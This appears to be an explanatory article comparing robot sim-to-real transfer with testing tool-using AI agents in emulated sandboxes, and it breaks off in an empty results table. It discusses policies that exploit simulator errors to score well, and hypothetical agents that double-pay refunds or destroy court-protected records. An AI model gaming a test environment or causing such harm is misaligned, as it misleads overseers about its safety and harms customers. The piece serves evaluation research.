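# Testing AI agents in emulated tool sandboxes compared with simulation before real-robot deployment

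## Simulators, tool sandboxes and the gap to reality

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would respond to a command. Engineers use it to train and test a controller before that controller moves a real machine. A tool sandbox does a similar job for a software agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a database query, a payment request or an email. The sandbox answers the agent's calls without acting on the live systems the tools normally reach. Developers watch how the agent behaves there before deciding whether to give it live access, meaning permission to act on systems that people or organisations depend on. That decision is reliable only if the sandbox closely resembles the live systems.

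Real robots are slow and expensive to experiment on, and they break. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) credit simulation with scalability, safety, efficiency and repeatability. An engineer can restart a simulated trial from exactly the same position, but not a physical one. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and this kind of training has produced drone controllers that beat human champions at racing. But no simulator is perfect, and a policy (the rule a robot or agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed) can score well by exploiting a simulator error, then endanger the robot and anyone near it once deployed.

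Unlike robots, databases are cheap to run and do not wear out, so the main reason to keep software agents off live systems during testing is the harm they could do there. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tests office-work agents on imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services, cites irreversible changes and unreproducible results as reasons to avoid live services. Live business tools also limit the rate of requests and often have no isolated test version, according to *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026). An agent that can only read may not need a sandbox, and the survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) allows for testing simple agents of this kind directly in their working environment.

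### The dormant accounts

A hypothetical online retailer, whose customers keep prepaid balances, has 20,000 accounts that nobody has used for two years. It tells an agent to close them, refund the balances and notify the owners. The agent can look up and close accounts in a database, send refunds through an outside payment service, and send email.

The task is clerical, but several of its steps are irreversible actions, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, or that undoing them takes effort or money comparable to the harm. Nobody can recall a delivered email. If closing an account also erases its order history, the history is lost unless somebody kept a copy. Money sent to the wrong card may be returned, but only after weeks of correspondence.

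### States, actions and transitions

Roboticists describe this sort of situation with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker that cannot see everything. Its parts carry over to the retailer's agent without much strain:

- The state, s_t, is everything about the world at step t that bears on what happens next. For the retailer it includes account records, refunds under way and delivered messages, along with facts that no database holds, such as the death of an account's owner.
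- The observation, z_t, is the part of this that reaches the agent, with probability O(z_t | s_t). A robot gets camera images and joint angles. The agent gets text.
- The action, a_t, is a motor command or a tool call with its arguments.
- The transition, T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), gives the probability of each possible next state once the action has taken place.
- The reward, R(s_t, a_t), is a number that scores the step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

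At each step, the policy receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a new observation. M_s denotes the simulated environment and M_r the real one. The policy is the same in both, but the transitions and observations differ, and sometimes the rewards do too.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply this scheme to tool-calling agents in arguing that agent testing faces the same gap between simulation and reality that roboticists have long dealt with. In their version, the available tools make up the action space, and the transition is the environment's response after a tool runs. Benchmark tools usually respond immediately and successfully, whereas real services can time out or return incomplete answers.

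The phrase "the environment's response" covers both the tool's reply and the change in the world, and it helps to separate the two. Each sample in *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that imitate tool environments, lists the state, action, next state and observation separately. In the retailer's case, the observation is the text "refund accepted", while the next state includes whether the money has left the retailer's bank. A sandbox can reproduce the text exactly without changing any underlying state.

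### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the environments, and consists mainly of a dynamics part and a perception part:

```
G_dyn  = E over (s, a) from M_r of  D( T_s(· | s, a) ‖ T_r(· | s, a) )
G_perc = E over s from M_r of       D( O_s(· | s) ‖ O_r(· | s) )
```

Here D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and E denotes an average. The first line is the average gap between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the truth, taken over the situations and actions that occur in the real environment. The second line is the same average for sensor readings or tool replies. Both averages weight each situation by how often it occurs.

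The performance gap concerns one policy π. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that the policy can expect in a given environment. Then

```
G_perf = | J_s(π) − J_r(π) |
```

Liu and colleagues drop the absolute value and keep the sign. This matters for a safety decision because a sandbox that makes an agent look worse than it is wastes effort, while one that makes it look better lets a bad agent pass.

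Robotics has several remedies for both gaps, from measuring the robot more carefully to randomly varying the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot in practice replicate real dynamics exactly and does not need to, since a policy can be robust to the differences that remain.

Suppose the real payment service leaves 30% of refunds pending overnight, while the sandbox settles every refund at once. If D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, the sandbox's error at every refund call is 0.30. Two agents earn one point for each account they close, refund exactly once and follow up with an email. The first agent sends each refund once, whatever status comes back. It averages 0.92 points per account both in the sandbox and live, so its performance gap is zero. The second agent treats "pending"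 as a failure and sends the refund again. It also averages 0.92 in the sandbox, which never returns "pending". Live, it earns nothing on 30% of the accounts, so its average drops to 0.7 × 0.92, or about 0.64. The same sandbox error therefore goes with a performance gap of zero for the first agent and 0.28 for the second.

So when a developer measures a small performance gap with one agent, the result applies to that agent in that sandbox, and the developer cannot assume it holds for the next model. The gap may even be small by chance, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if half the accounts hold money and half are empty, an agent could score 1.0 on the funded accounts and 0.8 on the empty ones in the sandbox, but 0.8 and 1.0 live. Both averages are 0.9, so there is no overall gap, although the sandbox score is off by 0.2 for each kind of account. If 90% of the accounts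 in a live batch held money, the agent's live score would fall to 0.82.

### A small gap with a catastrophe inside it

Two of the retailer's 20,000 accounts belong to estates in a legal dispute, and a court has ordered the retailer to preserve their records. The sandbox contains no such accounts. An agent averages 0.95 points per account in the sandbox and on ordinary live accounts, but it scores zero on these two because it destroys the evidence. Its live average is 0.9499, so the performance gap is about 0.0001, too small to notice. If the scoring instead deducted 5,000 points for each account whose records the agent destroys, the live average would fall to about 0.45 and the gap would grow to 0.5, although the agent's behavior is the same. The first gap was small because even the worst possible outcome lowered an account's score by only one point.

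Reinforcement-learning theory has a formal result here, the simulation lemma, which converts errors in a simulator into a limit on the performance gap. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version for an agent that sees the full state and for rewards between 0 and 1:

```
| V_s(π) − V_r(π) |  ≤  ε_R / (1 − γ)  +  γ ε_T / ( 2 (1 − γ)² )
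```

V is the policy's value from any starting state, ε_R is the largest error in the reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities, summed over next states. The limit holds only if the transition error stays within ε_T in every state, including states that no developer anticipated. It is also loose. With γ = 0.99, perfect rewards and ε_T = 0.01, half a percent of the probability goes to the wrong next state at each step, and the formula allows a gap of 49.5 on a scale that runs to 100. Lobel and Parr prove a sharper limit, about 33 for the same numbers, and show that no better one exists under these assumptions. A small error at each step can therefore change the value by a third of the scale over a long task.

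*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives another version of the lemma, which replaces the worst-case error with an average over the situations the policy meets in the simulator. If the average error is one in 10,000 and γ is again 0.99, the gap is at most about 2 on the same scale of 100. The theorem is correct and fairly reassuring, and the two estates are consistent with it, because rewards between 0 and 1 limit how much any single disaster can lower the score. If the reward scale is widened to include a loss of 5,000 points, the limit on the gap grows about 5,000 times and no longer rules anything out.

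Test designers can penalize harm more heavily than failure. ClawsBench, by Li and colleagues, scores safety tasks from −1 to 1, so an agent that does nothing gets 0 and one that leaks confidential data or deletes protected mail gets a negative score. Unlike a plain success rate, this separates harm from mere failure. A one-in-10,000 event still won't be visible in an average, so testers have to look for such events directly.

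Finding rare failures by direct testing takes many runs. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, about 30,000 independent runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε episodes. One of the paper's simulated humanoids, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues reduced the number of episodes needed to find a fall to a median of 33 by learning from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent which starting positions were likely to end in one. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the queries most likely to draw out a bad response, and forecasts behaviour at up to a thousand times the number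 of queries tested. These methods make rare failures easier to find or predict, but neither would help with the disputed estates, because the agent never encounters such accounts in a sandbox that lacks them.

Where a simulator is accurate can matter more than its average accuracy. Aljalbout and colleagues report that in one line of robotics research, models accurate near high-reward behaviour led to better control than uniformly accurate models. Someone testing for harm should instead want accuracy around the closures and double payments that a good agent seldom comes near.

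### Kinds of test environment

Tool sandboxes differ in how much real software they use to produce replies. Emulated tools are at one end, with a language model writing their replies. When the retailer's agent asks for a refund, a second model reads the tool's description and the scenario and composes a plausible answer. The customer-support evaluation mentioned above emulates 281 tools from a company's production catalogue in this way. Snowglobe, a commercial system that appears in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), sends each call to the model that is already playing the customer in that conversation. It keeps no database, so no software subtracts the refund from the balance, and a later query shows the right figure only if the model's replies are consistent.

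A replica service is a coded imitation of an outside service that keeps its own state. Each of the five ClawsBench services has a database, and the evaluator compares its contents before and after the agent's work. In a replica of the payment service, a refund reduces a stored balance, leaving nothing to pay out on a second request, provided the programmers coded that rule.

Containerised environments run real software in an isolated, resettable copy of a computer system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to start a fresh container from a known image for each episode and destroy it at the end. The retailer could run its actual database program in a container, with a copy of its tables. A container isolated from the host machine can still have network access. The containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*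 (2026), for example, let a model reach network resources and install software during a task.

The payment provider will not let the retailer copy its servers, so the retailer would have to combine a containerised database with a replica or an emulation of the payment service. Such mixtures are common. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests how well agents follow long instructions, combines a containerised workspace with coded versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Jira and Shopify. In *SWE-World* (2026), a programming agent edits real files, while a trained model predicts what the agent's code would print. Most tools in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) run on local mock servers, but the agent connects to a real Slack workspace because a local equivalent is hard to build.

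*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 agent-safety benchmarks published up to March 2026 by how realistic their environments are, from emulated tools to live systems. One benchmark used emulated tools, 34 fell into a broad "sandboxed" class that includes synthetic tools and structured imitations, four used containers and one used a live environment.

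Running more real software makes an environment better for some purposes but not all. An emulator can produce an account under court order in seconds, whereas a container with a tidy copy of last year's tables may not hold a single one. Only the live service can show whether the provider really leaves 30% of refunds pending, but testing there would use the money of the retailer's customers.

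## How robotics moves a policy from simulation to hardware

Roboticists face much the same decision as the retailer. A policy does well in the simulator, and someone has to decide what else must happen before anyone relies on it. Aljalbout and colleagues condense common practice into six steps:

1. Build a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the task.
2. Reduce each part of the reality gap as far as possible.
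3. Choose training methods that can cope with the gap that remains.
4. Train the policy in simulation, ideally on many simulated robots at once.
5. Evaluate the policy in the real environment.
6. Adjust the simulator in light of the real results, and train again.

The process includes evaluation on the real robot, and the last step depends on the results. A team that stops after step 4 has a policy that works in a simulator but can only guess how it will behave on the robot. Engineers start hardware trials under tight restrictions and relax them gradually. If they have several policies, they can also check how closely simulated and real scores correlate.

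### Where simulators and robots differ

Much of the reality gap comes from simplifications that keep a simulator fast. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues covers these six, among others:

| Source of error | Usual simulation | Real hardware | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Rigid bodies touch at points and obey a simple friction rule | Materials deform, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping | An object slips from a grip that held in simulation |
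| Actuator delay | Motors deliver the commanded torque at once | Motors, gears and electronics respond late and unevenly | Jerky or unstable movement, especially at speed |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed average size | Errors vary with distance, surface and temperature, and persist from one reading to the next | A policy that tolerated simulated noise fails on real readings |
| Wear | Parts keep their original properties | Stiffness and play in the joints change with use | Performance drifts, or new vibrations appear |
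| Human behaviour | People follow preset paths or react in simple ways | People respond to context, often irrationally | The policy relies on reactions that real people do not give |
| Communication loss | Messages arrive promptly and intact | Messages arrive late or not at all | The robot freezes, slows down or makes jerky fallback movements |

An engineer can measure a motor's delay and enter it in the simulator, but no comparable measurement exists for how a passer-by will react to the robot.

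Other differences come from the way engineers set up the experiment. Real robots usually have safety mechanisms that their simulated versions lack. Software may enforce a virtual wall, motor electronics may cap the current, and a robot that loses its connection may slow to a safe stop. A policy trained without these mechanisms may respond badly when one of them takes over. One remedy is to run the same safety code in simulation and on the robot, as *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) does for the joint limits of walking robots. When a joint nears the end of its range, the software shifts the commanded position so that the torque towards the limit fades to zero, while the joint can still move away freely.

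A simulator can also compute rewards from information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact location of every collision. This does little harm if the information is used only in training. Bjelonic and colleagues train their policy alongside a second network, called a critic, that estimates future reward. The critic receives 353 numbers, including the friction of the ground and which feet are touching it. The policy receives only 48, all available on the real robot, where it runs without the critic. Problems arise when a controller needs the reward while it is running, or when engineers want to score the real robot by the simulator's rule. For example, a driving simulator can measure exactly how far a car is from the middle of the road. To get the same number for a real model car, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, had to train a network to estimate it from camera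 images. The estimates were off by about 2.3 cm on average, on a track 52 cm wide.

A simulated episode can begin in a state that would be impractical to arrange on a real robot. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot to get up after a fall. They created starting positions by dropping the simulated robot from a height of one metre with its body and legs at random angles. The real robot weighs about 32 kg and would probably not survive many such drops. These starting positions make training more varied, but the policy then practises on a different mix of situations from the one it will meet in use.

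### Making the simulator more accurate

System identification means setting a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. Bjelonic and colleagues hold the robot's body fixed in the air and swing its legs at a steadily rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. They then fit four parameters for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and position offset) and one delay shared by the whole robot, for a total of 49 parameters on a typical four-legged robot with 12 joints.

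To find them, the researchers run 4,096 copies of the simulator with different parameter values and replay the recorded commands in each. They score each copy by its average squared error,

```
ℓ = (1/k) Σ_i ‖ q_i(real) − q_i(sim) ‖²
```

where q_i is the list of joint positions at the i-th of k moments. An evolutionary search draws new values near the best ones and repeats the process. Bjelonic and colleagues report reliable transfer to three main robots and ten others, without any random variation of the robots' own dynamics during training.

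The range of motion in the recording limits how good the fit can be. Legs swinging in the air provide no data about the ground, so Bjelonic and colleagues still vary ground friction and terrain during training. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found that a simulated model car matched the real one better on right turns than on left turns. Its turning radius was 0.16 m too small on right turns, where the real radius was 1.14 m, and 0.81 m too small on left turns, where the real radius was 1.79 m. They suspect that the simulator was calibrated using right turns.

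Joint recordings are also not enough to tell some parameters apart. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and controller gains by the same factor leaves its trajectory unchanged. They therefore treat the gains as known and fit only the other parameters.

Better parameter values do not help much when the simulator's equations have the wrong form, for instance when they treat a soft arm as rigid. Engineers can then add a learned residual model, which is a network that predicts the simulator's error from real recordings. In its simplest form,

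```
s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)
```

where f_sim is the simulator's prediction and r is the learned correction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a residual model for fast drones that supplies the aerodynamic forces and torques missing from the physics. Other versions correct the command before it enters the simulator. A residual model can repair errors that nobody knows how to write down as equations, but outside the range of its recordings the correction is a guess.

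### Training for the gap that remains

In domain randomisation, engineers accept that the simulator has errors and vary masses, friction, delays, lighting and other properties widely during training, so that the real values are more likely to fall within the range covered. If a policy can walk with any body mass between 27 and 37 kg, the engineers do not need to know that the true mass is 32 kg. Some teams widen the ranges as the policy improves, and others estimate them from real data.

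Hwangbo and colleagues note that this kind of robustness can reduce performance, since one policy has to suit many hypothetical robots. Randomisation also varies only the properties that the simulator already represents, so varying friction, for example, will not add a glass wall to a simulated corridor that lacks one.

Engineers also commonly restrict the robot to slow movement, because delays, sensor noise and errors in the simulated physics have less effect at low speed. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work on robot arms in which near-static movement made transfer more reliable. The results then apply only to slow movement, so engineers need new tests before they let the robot speed up.

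### A walking robot in detail

Hwangbo and colleagues used ANYmal, a quadruped robot about the size of a medium dog. A motor moves each of its 12 joints through a spring. Standard physics describes the rigid parts of the body well, but the springs, gears and nested control loops together make the motors very hard to model. The team therefore simulated the body with standard physics and trained a small neural network to simulate the motors. The network predicts the torque at a joint from the joint's velocity and position error, both now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds.

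Recording the training data took less than four minutes because all 12 motors supplied data at once. On recordings not used for training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised motor that responds instantly. When the finished walking policies drove the robot, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74, presumably because the policies moved the legs in ways that the recordings covered less well.

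The team also trained the policy on 30 randomised versions of the robot, with masses changed by up to 15% and centres of mass shifted by up to 2 cm, and added strong noise to the velocity readings. Learning to walk took about four hours on a desktop computer and covered nine days of simulated time.

When commanded to move at 1.6 metres per second, the robot reached 1.58 in simulation and 1.5 in reality. ANYmal's previous record was 1.2. The researchers also trained policies with the idealised motor and with a detailed hand-built motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. Both policies fell before completing one step on the real robot. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so the comparison is good evidence that the motor model made the difference.

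The policy for getting up after a fall worked on its first attempt on hardware. The team then relaxed a limit on joint speed, and the robot got up from all nine positions they tried. This is a small example of real evaluation leading to an adjustment. Over more than three months of heavy use, the policies kept working despite equipment changes of about 2 kg and a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff. This is better evidence of robustness than the nine recoveries, because a policy that failed 28% of the time would still succeed on all nine attempts in about one in 20 such tests.

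Hwangbo and colleagues also found that policies with similar scores in simulation could perform very differently on the robot if their networks used different activation functions, the formulas that shape each unit's output. They attribute this to functions with no upper limit, which can produce extreme commands in states the policy never encountered in training.

### Simulator exploitation

Roboticists call it simulator exploitation when a policy scores well by using an error in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) cites a case that Kadian and colleagues documented in 2020, in which simulated robots took shortcuts through space that a real robot could not enter.

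A policy can learn to exploit a simulator's errors. If a simulator lets a robot that clips a corner slide along the wall and carry on, a policy that cuts corners arrives sooner than one that steers around them, so training rewards cutting corners. On hardware, the same policy drives the robot into walls.

Exploitation of a simulator error is worse than an ordinary modelling error because it can reverse the ranking of policies. The policy with the best simulated score may be the one that relies most on the error, so a team that selects by score alone may choose it. Engineers can correct the error and retrain, randomise the property involved so that the policy no longer gains from the error, or penalise extreme and abrupt actions. They first have to notice the exploitation, either by watching the simulated robot or by running the policy on a real one.

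A more realistic simulator does not necessarily solve the problem. Chua and colleagues also cite work by Truong and colleagues (2022) suggesting that navigation policies can transfer better from simpler simulators.

### Task success and safety

Chua and colleagues tested their navigation policy on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. The robot had to find objects such as a fridge or a laptop on one floor of a university building. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% reported for the same method in simulation. The simulation used different buildings and mostly different target objects, so the 8.4-point difference does not isolate the effect of moving from simulation to hardware.

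In 15 of the 36 failures, the robot stopped at the wrong object, in 14 it ran out of time, and in five it entered an area the researchers had declared off limits. In the other two, an operator stopped the robot as it headed towards a glass wall. The depth camera had not registered the glass, so the policy chose a goal in the office behind it and the planning software planned a path through the glass. Spot's own collision detection did not react either.

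Walking towards a glass wall and failing to find a whiteboard marker count equally as failures in the success rate. Chua and colleagues also report an adjusted rate that excludes the seven trials with an emergency stop or an off-limits area. This raises the rate to 50.8%, closer to the simulated result. The adjustment is reasonable for judging how well the robot searches, but it removes the trials that matter most for judging its safety. The researchers treat the glass as a serious limitation and conclude that the system needs close supervision.

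All seven of those trials began from the same starting point, one of two that the team used. If the team had used only the other, they would have completed 33 trials without an emergency stop and might never have learned about the glass. A clean record therefore needs a description of the hazards the robot met, how often it met them and what prevented harm each time, all of which can differ between two policies with the same success rate.

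### The same car in simulation and on the track

Two experiments with model self-driving cars directly compare failures in simulation with failures in reality. Stocco and colleagues built a simulated copy of a 1:16 scale car and its 11-metre track. They tested three lane-keeping networks in 642 one-lap runs, half simulated and half physical. In most runs they distorted the camera image with effects such as blur, fog or noise, and in the rest they added an adversarial pattern, a small change to the image calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. They gave each run a severity score from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track for good in the first section.

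| Change to the image | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion (285 pairs of runs) | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial pattern (36 pairs) | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

The laps a car completes without failure in simulation matter most to a developer deciding what to release. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 conditions in which the simulated car passed. The real car failed in 25 of them, and in 21 of those 25 it left the track and could not recover.

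The simulation did help show which passes to distrust. Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much the steering varied. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the passes on the real car would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures. In the four it would have missed, the car left the track for good.

On ordinary laps, the steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, yet the cars followed different paths. Anyone who compared only the networks' outputs would have judged the simulator accurate. An important weakness of the experiment is that the team trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones, so some of the mismatches may come from the networks and not from the simulator. Stocco and colleagues also conclude that developers can reliably test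 adversarial patterns in simulation alone, but 36 pairs of runs on one track are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Lambertenghi and colleagues avoided the problem of separate networks by running the same software in both worlds. They compared two driving systems on a similar model car. The modular system detects obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and then plans a path around them. The end-to-end system is a single network, trained on real camera images, that turns each image into driving commands. The team also tried a mixed setup, in which the real car drives with its real sensors while software inserts simulated objects into the sensor data. On an easy course neither system ever failed. The other results, as failures out of the number of runs, were as follows:

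| System and course | Simulation | Mixed setup | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The modular system looked safer in simulation than it was on the real car. To find out why, the team bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The failures on the real car then disappeared, so the cause was faulty obstacle detection, which the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden.

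On the hard course, the end-to-end network left the road in every simulated run, probably because the simulated images looked so unlike the real ones it had trained on, but the real car had no trouble. In the new room, the real car failed every time and the simulated one never did. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this happened because the simulator's visuals stayed the same and didn't reproduce the room's different appearance. The network's simulated score was therefore too low on the hard course and too high in the new room, so a developer could not have corrected it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

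The samples are so small that a split of four failures against none in eight runs each, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The test with the bypassed sensor is therefore stronger evidence than the counts. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulator may have exaggerated the gap, although they expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators.

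The mixed setup matched the real car's failure count in every test. It needs a real car and a motion-tracking system, so it costs more than simulation, but the car can run into a simulated obstacle without damage.

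## Tools emulated by a language model

When a language model emulates a tool, it predicts what the tool would return, whereas a robot simulator computes each next state from equations that engineers can inspect and correct.

Ruan and colleagues introduced this method for safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu. According to Li and colleagues' review of agent-safety benchmarks, ToolEmu uses GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools from 36 toolkits and has 144 test cases covering nine categories of risk. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the instructions often leave out a safety constraint, so an agent can do serious harm by acting on a guess. The retailer's order to close dormant accounts would make a good test case because it does not mention accounts under a court order.

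### One emulated call

Suppose the retailer's agent asks to close account 4471. In a sandbox of this kind, the following happens:

1. Software intercepts the call, so it never reaches the live database.
2. The software sends the emulator the tool's specification (what the tool does, which arguments it takes and what its results look like), the scenario, the history of earlier calls and replies, and the new call.
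3. The emulator writes a plausible reply, such as "Account 4471 closed".
4. The software adds the call and the reply to the history, and the agent chooses its next action.
5. When the agent has finished, a second language model, the judge, reads the whole history and rates how likely the agent's actions were to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be.

The judge needs the whole history because some harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, a second refund to the same account loses money even though the first was correct.

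Some emulators divide step 3 further. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), the emulator checks that the action exists and that its preconditions hold, works out the result, updates the state and then replies in a format that the scenario file prescribes. The conventional emulator only predicts the next reply. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write this as a probability distribution, which in the notation used above is

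```
z_{t+1}  ~  p_θ( · | d, h_t, a_t )
```

where d is the description of the environment, h_t the history, a_t the call and θ the parameters of the language model. The state s_t does not appear, so the emulator has to infer it from the text at every call.

### What emulation saves

Nobody has to program an emulated tool, license it or keep up with changes to it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *GTM* that a web search service typically takes two to three seconds per query and may allow only 100 queries a minute. At that rate, a million queries take about a week. Ren and colleagues instead trained a small model to imitate more than 20,000 tools. Li and colleagues put testing time at about 15 minutes with ToolEmu and about eight hours with a real sandbox.

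Testers can also have an emulator produce rare situations. *SafeAgent* (2025) uses two emulators. The standard one receives the user's instruction, the history and the current tool call. The adversarial one also receives a description of the risk it should provoke, so when the agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, the emulator can fill it with confidential data. The retailer could have such an emulator attach a court order to any account to see how the agent responds.

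Testers can let the agent complete a harmful plan because no money moves and no email leaves the sandbox. On a live system, they would have to stop it at the first harmful step.

### State held only in text

Long and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes the file report.txt. The command may return nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. Since no earlier reply records the deletion, the emulator has to infer it from the command and keep later replies consistent with it.

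The retailer's sandbox has the same problem. Suppose that closing an account deletes its balance and stored card. A careless agent closes account 4471 before refunding the $35 in it, then requests the refund sixty calls later. The live service would reject the request because the card has been deleted. The emulator has lost track of the deletion and returns "refund accepted", the usual response to a well-formed request. The judge reads that the agent closed the account, refunded the money and notified the owner, so it passes the agent.

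The same error can also count against a careful agent. The agent refunds the $35, closes the account, and then searches for dormant accounts that still hold money. The live database would return no accounts, but the emulator still lists account 4471 with a balance of $35. The agent therefore pays again, and the judge reports a double payment.

Long and colleagues measured how often actions that succeed in an emulated game fail in the real one. They had an agent play two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks). The agent attempted each task once in the real game and once in a version emulated by a prompted language model. They then replayed the actions from the emulated run in the real game.

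| Game | Success in the real game | Success in the emulator | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (100 tasks) | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| SciWorld (40 tasks) | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |

In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which the game does not support. The emulator reported that the box was in place, and its later replies were consistent with that false report. The real game ignores the command, so the agent keeps holding the box and the same actions fail when replayed there.

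In at least 94 of the 100 ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded in the emulator with actions that would have failed in the real game. Comparing the two success rates would not reveal this, because they differ by only four percentage points. When Long and colleagues stored the state outside the prompt and checked each change against rules drawn from logs of the real games, the replayed runs succeeded in 85% of ALFWorld tasks and 60% of SciWorld tasks. This emulator correctly reported that "put" had done nothing with the tissue box, and the agent then found the valid command, "move".

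Newer language models make better emulators but still lose track of state. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a history and a final action, and compared each predicted response with the result of executing the action. GPT-6 Astra was right on 49.6% of the 1,632 items and the runner-up, Grok 4.6, on 28.1%. Average accuracy over all models was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only objects that it named, and 5.1% when it also changed others, as when closing an account also deletes a card. GPT-6 Astra scored 34% on this last group.

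Average success also fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the event that decided the answer lay more than 40 turns back. Saban and colleagues do not claim that distance causes the errors. The far items are mostly audits with many values, and a single wrong value fails the whole answer. A comparison of near and far items built by the same procedure showed no difference, although few of those items reached back more than 300 turns.

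One of their examples shows why such errors are hard to spot. A player in a game tried to craft another item after using up a crafting quota eleven turns earlier. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would succeed, with a running count of two out of two, but the attempt failed in the actual game. A reader who had not kept count would see nothing wrong with the predicted reply.

A provider's safety filter can also stop an emulator from replying. Four Claude models refused 3,696 requests in GlobeBench, nearly all because of safeguards against cyber harm. Such refusals could seriously hinder a tester who wants an emulator to write phishing emails.

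### What documentation leaves out

Even with a perfect memory, an emulator has only the information in its training data and its prompt. Lin and Milani Fard (2025), in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to stop the five programs that use the most processing power. ToolEmu has no access to the user's computer, so it returns made-up programs with random identification numbers. The emulation therefore cannot show whether stopping the user's real programs would do damage.

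Lin and Milani Fard propose running the agent's first read-only commands on the real machine and passing the results to the emulator. This gives the emulator real program names, but even a read-only command may reveal a password. Their experiments test the judge, not the emulator's accuracy with these results, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Error messages are another weak point. Ren and colleagues generated four kinds of error to train their tool imitator, all caused by faults in the call: an argument of the wrong type, a missing argument, an argument that does not exist and an unsuitable value. A payment provider also refuses valid calls, for example because of a monthly refund limit or a fraud check, and its public documentation may not explain when. If an agent has encountered only generic errors, it has not practised handling these refusals, and its developer has not seen whether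 it waits, asks for help or keeps retrying.

### EnvSimBench

*EnvSimBench* measures how well language models predict the effect of a single call. For each of 400 samples, a model receives the complete state before the call, the call itself and the program code of the tool. It has to write the reply and list every change to the state. The benchmark scores the two separately:

```
reply match = 1 if  ẑ = z,               otherwise 0
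state match = 1 if  Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′,    otherwise 0
```

Here z is the correct reply, ẑ the predicted one, Δ̂ the predicted list of changes, and s and s′ the true states before and after the call. Apply makes the listed changes to s.

The correct answers come from running the code, so no human or model has to judge them. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini produced the calls. The samples cover 167 small synthetic programs, including a fund manager and a login system. The labels are exact, but the programs are simpler than a commercial service.

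The benchmark compares seven general-purpose models from seven companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. All seven ran without extended reasoning. The ranges below go from the worst model to the best.

| Effect of the call | Samples | Reply match | State match |
|---|---|---|---|
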